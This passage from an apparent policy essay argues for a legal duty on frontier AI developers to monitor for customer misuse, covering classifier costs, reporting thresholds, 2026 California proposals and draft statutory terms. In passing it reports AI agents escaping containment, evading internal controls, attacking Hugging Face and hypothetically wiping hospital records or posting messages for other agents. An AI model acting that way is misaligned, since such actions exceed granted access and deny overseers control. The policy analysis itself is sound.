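Cost is the weakest objection to a monitoring duty for the largest companies. Two million dollars is 0.4 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large under SB 53. The two million is an invented figure and may be too low, but the cost of classifiers, a major component of monitoring, has been falling. Early in 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers which blocked requests for help with weapons added 23.7 per cent to the computing cost of answering and made its model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. A year later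 it described a new design that added a small fraction of that cost and refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and companies also have to pay people to review what the classifiers flag.

A frontier developer with few customers and little revenue might struggle to staff a review team around the clock, although it would also have fewer conversations to review. A legislature could let such a developer buy review services from a larger company or a specialist firm.

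Banks over-report because the threshold for suspicion is low and the fines for missing anything are heavy. Requiring reports of incidents that harmed nobody would not cause the same over-reporting if staff had to confirm each incident first. The 80 or more losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted would have produced fewer than two reports a week, even if all of them had happened in one year. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, about 16 a week, and could have reported most of them as a monthly count. OES would still need people to read the reports. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, include the triage of incident information among the design choices that will shape California's system for years.

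### What each change would fix

Legislators have at least six ways to strengthen the present laws. Some broaden the narrow definition of a reportable incident and others address the failure to monitor for incidents, but none does both.

| Change | Does it fix the narrow definition? | Does it fix not looking? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reporting threshold | Yes | No, and it gives a developer slightly more reason not to look |
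| Reasonable-belief trigger | No | Only where staff have the facts and avoid the conclusion |
| Required monitoring programme | No | Yes, as far as the programme extends |
| Protection for companies that find and report their own incidents | No | Partly, because finding an incident costs them less |
| Better channels for outsiders | No | Partly, because outsiders notice some of what the developer missed |
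| Independent audit | No | Only if the developer has a duty or a promise that the auditor can check |

For the state to learn about plots such as a poisoning, a legislature would have to both require monitoring and lower the reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold alone would bring the state more reports, but only of what developers happen to find. A developer that was only required to monitor could catch a plot, close the account and tell nobody. For misuse, the new threshold could be a confirmed attempt, so that a developer would report whenever it closed an account because staff reasonably believed that the customer was seeking the model's help to cause a catastrophe.

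A discount on SB 53's small fine would give a large developer little reason to come forward, because it has more to fear from a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, which was built partly on the company's own disclosures. Congress dealt with a similar fear in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which keeps companies' reports of cyberattacks out of evidence in court. A state could do the same for incident reports and still let victims and prosecutors use the underlying records. It should deny the protection to a company that comes forward only after a journalist has called, since the state would soon have learned most of what the company reported anyway.

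One small change would be to require OES to review reports from the public, which it may currently ignore. OES could then ask a developer about any incident that outsiders had reported and the developer had not. This would work better for attacks like the one on Hugging Face than for frauds in which nobody suspects that a model was involved.

Auditors could test monitoring without reading any real customer's conversations. They could open ordinary accounts, act out scripted plots, and record whether the developer noticed and how long a person took to read the alert. A developer that caught all of 50 staged plots might still be missing almost 6 per cent of plots like them, because a developer that missed 6 per cent would catch all 50 about one time in 20 (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05). Real attackers may also behave differently from the script. But even a rough test would reveal a company that catches 10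 of the 50, and no outsider can reliably identify such a company today.

### Where the current proposals fit

Most proposals from the second half of 2026 lower the reporting threshold or add audits. They respond to that summer's containment incidents and deal mainly with the conduct of models, not of customers.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, made the clearest call for a duty to monitor. On 21 August it asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

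This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" would bring in some near misses. But it might not cover an agent that wiped a hospital's records without copying them, or one that took over a public website to leave messages for other agents. It also leaves out attacks on the developer's own systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get round internal controls. The proposal would not require a company to read any of the alerts about its customers.

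Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reported. It also sought ways to place outside evaluators in AI companies and to have independent parties verify the companies' safety frameworks. Verification would make existing promises about monitoring easier to enforce, but it would not help where a developer had made no such promise.

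The answer came in the recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them:

- baseline safety standards set by the state, with independent testing through training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
- verified plans for shutting models down, and power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency
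- power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI

That summary mentions no duty to look for misuse by customers. Such a duty would most likely come from the baseline standards, because the state would write them and they would apply both before and after release. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings. If the standards included monitoring, these verifiers could run the staged plots.

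Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports California's plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. Wiblin adds that companies would bear the burden of proof, and that a court could forbid further development until a company showed that it complied. For monitoring, that burden could matter more than the new reporting threshold, because a company that kept no record of who had read its alerts could not show that anyone had.

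The plan would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, but public accounts of it do not mention any change to the word "discovering". If the word stays undefined, its meaning will matter more under the shorter deadline, because a developer that read it narrowly could delay its report by far more than 48 hours.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. The panel therefore suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Wiblin doubts there are yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. In 2026 California passed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to use an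 auditor.

State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would make major developers devote a set percentage of their research spending to safety, publish the figures and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. The money might produce better monitoring tools, but a company could spend all of it on studying how models reason and never examine a user's account. Another state senator, Jerry McNerney, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. As with the governor's standards, their effect on monitoring would depend on what the standards contain.

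The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, published on 10 November, supports the general aim, recommending that California ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government and strengthen its system for evaluating models. Since then, the state's recommendations have gone further on both points. Several contributors have moved to organisations with a stake in the result. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball at OpenAI and Michael Chen at OES.

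Whether any of this becomes law depends on the next governor. Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an order to let agencies start preparing before the bills passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but did not mention monitoring.

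Timing is another obstacle, because a law passed during 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. A law passed in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ends, as Wiblin says, not immediately, as Wolffe reported. Only an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house, takes effect immediately.

### Congress and the courts

Congress could override whatever California does, but it has declined to so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which doesn't require new legislation. Wiblin has heard that Congress will not take up an override before its new members arrive, and he expects that one would struggle to pass afterwards. He wants the state's plan to survive, so his forecast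 may be too optimistic.

The main federal bill on frontier risks, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme. Testing a model before release shows what it could do if misused, but not who is using it. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

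Lawsuits are the more immediate risk. Wiblin expects companies to argue that the new rules violate free speech, reach beyond California's borders or, in the case of shutdown orders, deny due process. The free speech argument is the most relevant to monitoring. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. That decision would be a direct obstacle to a duty to report "extremist" conversations. A duty to report that a customer tried to make a toxin is easier to defend because the report states a fact about a dangerous act.

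### Writing the duty

A statute that took account of all these objections might contain the following terms:

- **Who:** large frontier developers, and cloud companies that run frontier models for customers.
- **What to look for:** attempts to get help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks that could kill people. Only the legislature could add to the list.
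- **Standard:** a programme reasonably designed to detect these attempts, with the choice of tools left to the company.
- **Alerts:** a person reads the most serious ones within 24 hours, and the company employs enough people to do so.
- **Records:** the company keeps each serious alert, the conversation behind it and the decision for one year. It has no duty to keep anything else.
- **Reports:** the company tells OES about each confirmed attempt, without the customer's name or words.
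- **Tests:** auditors chosen by the state run staged plots every year.
- **Penalty:** for a missing or neglected programme, not for an attacker whom a sound programme missed.

The standard leaves methods open because classifiers that look sensible in 2027 may be obsolete by 2029. The 24-hour limit is exact because most of the failures that outsiders can prove involve warnings that nobody acted on. Exact rules are in tension with the Fourth Amendment, since the more precisely the state dictates a search, the more clearly it is a government search. Confining the list to mass-casualty dangers and withholding names from OES would help the state argue that its purpose is safety.

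If the law penalised developers only for failing to run a good monitoring programme, they would gain nothing by sending OES doubtful alerts that their staff had checked and dismissed. But a developer that ran a good programme and still missed the poisoner would owe the state no penalty. Victims could still sue it for negligence.

In the hypothetical toxin case, the developer would have broken this law a day after the unopened February alert, before the attack. The state would not have to prove what anyone knew. A company with no classifier or other way of noticing such a customer would be in breach from the day the law took effect.

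The penalty would have to be larger than SB 53's, because $1 million a year did not close the $1.4 million gap for the hypothetical developer that valued early discovery at $20 million. If the statute counted each week of neglect as a separate violation, the same $1 million maximum could add up to $52 million over a year. That would be enough to change the developer's decision even if the state caught only one offender in twenty.
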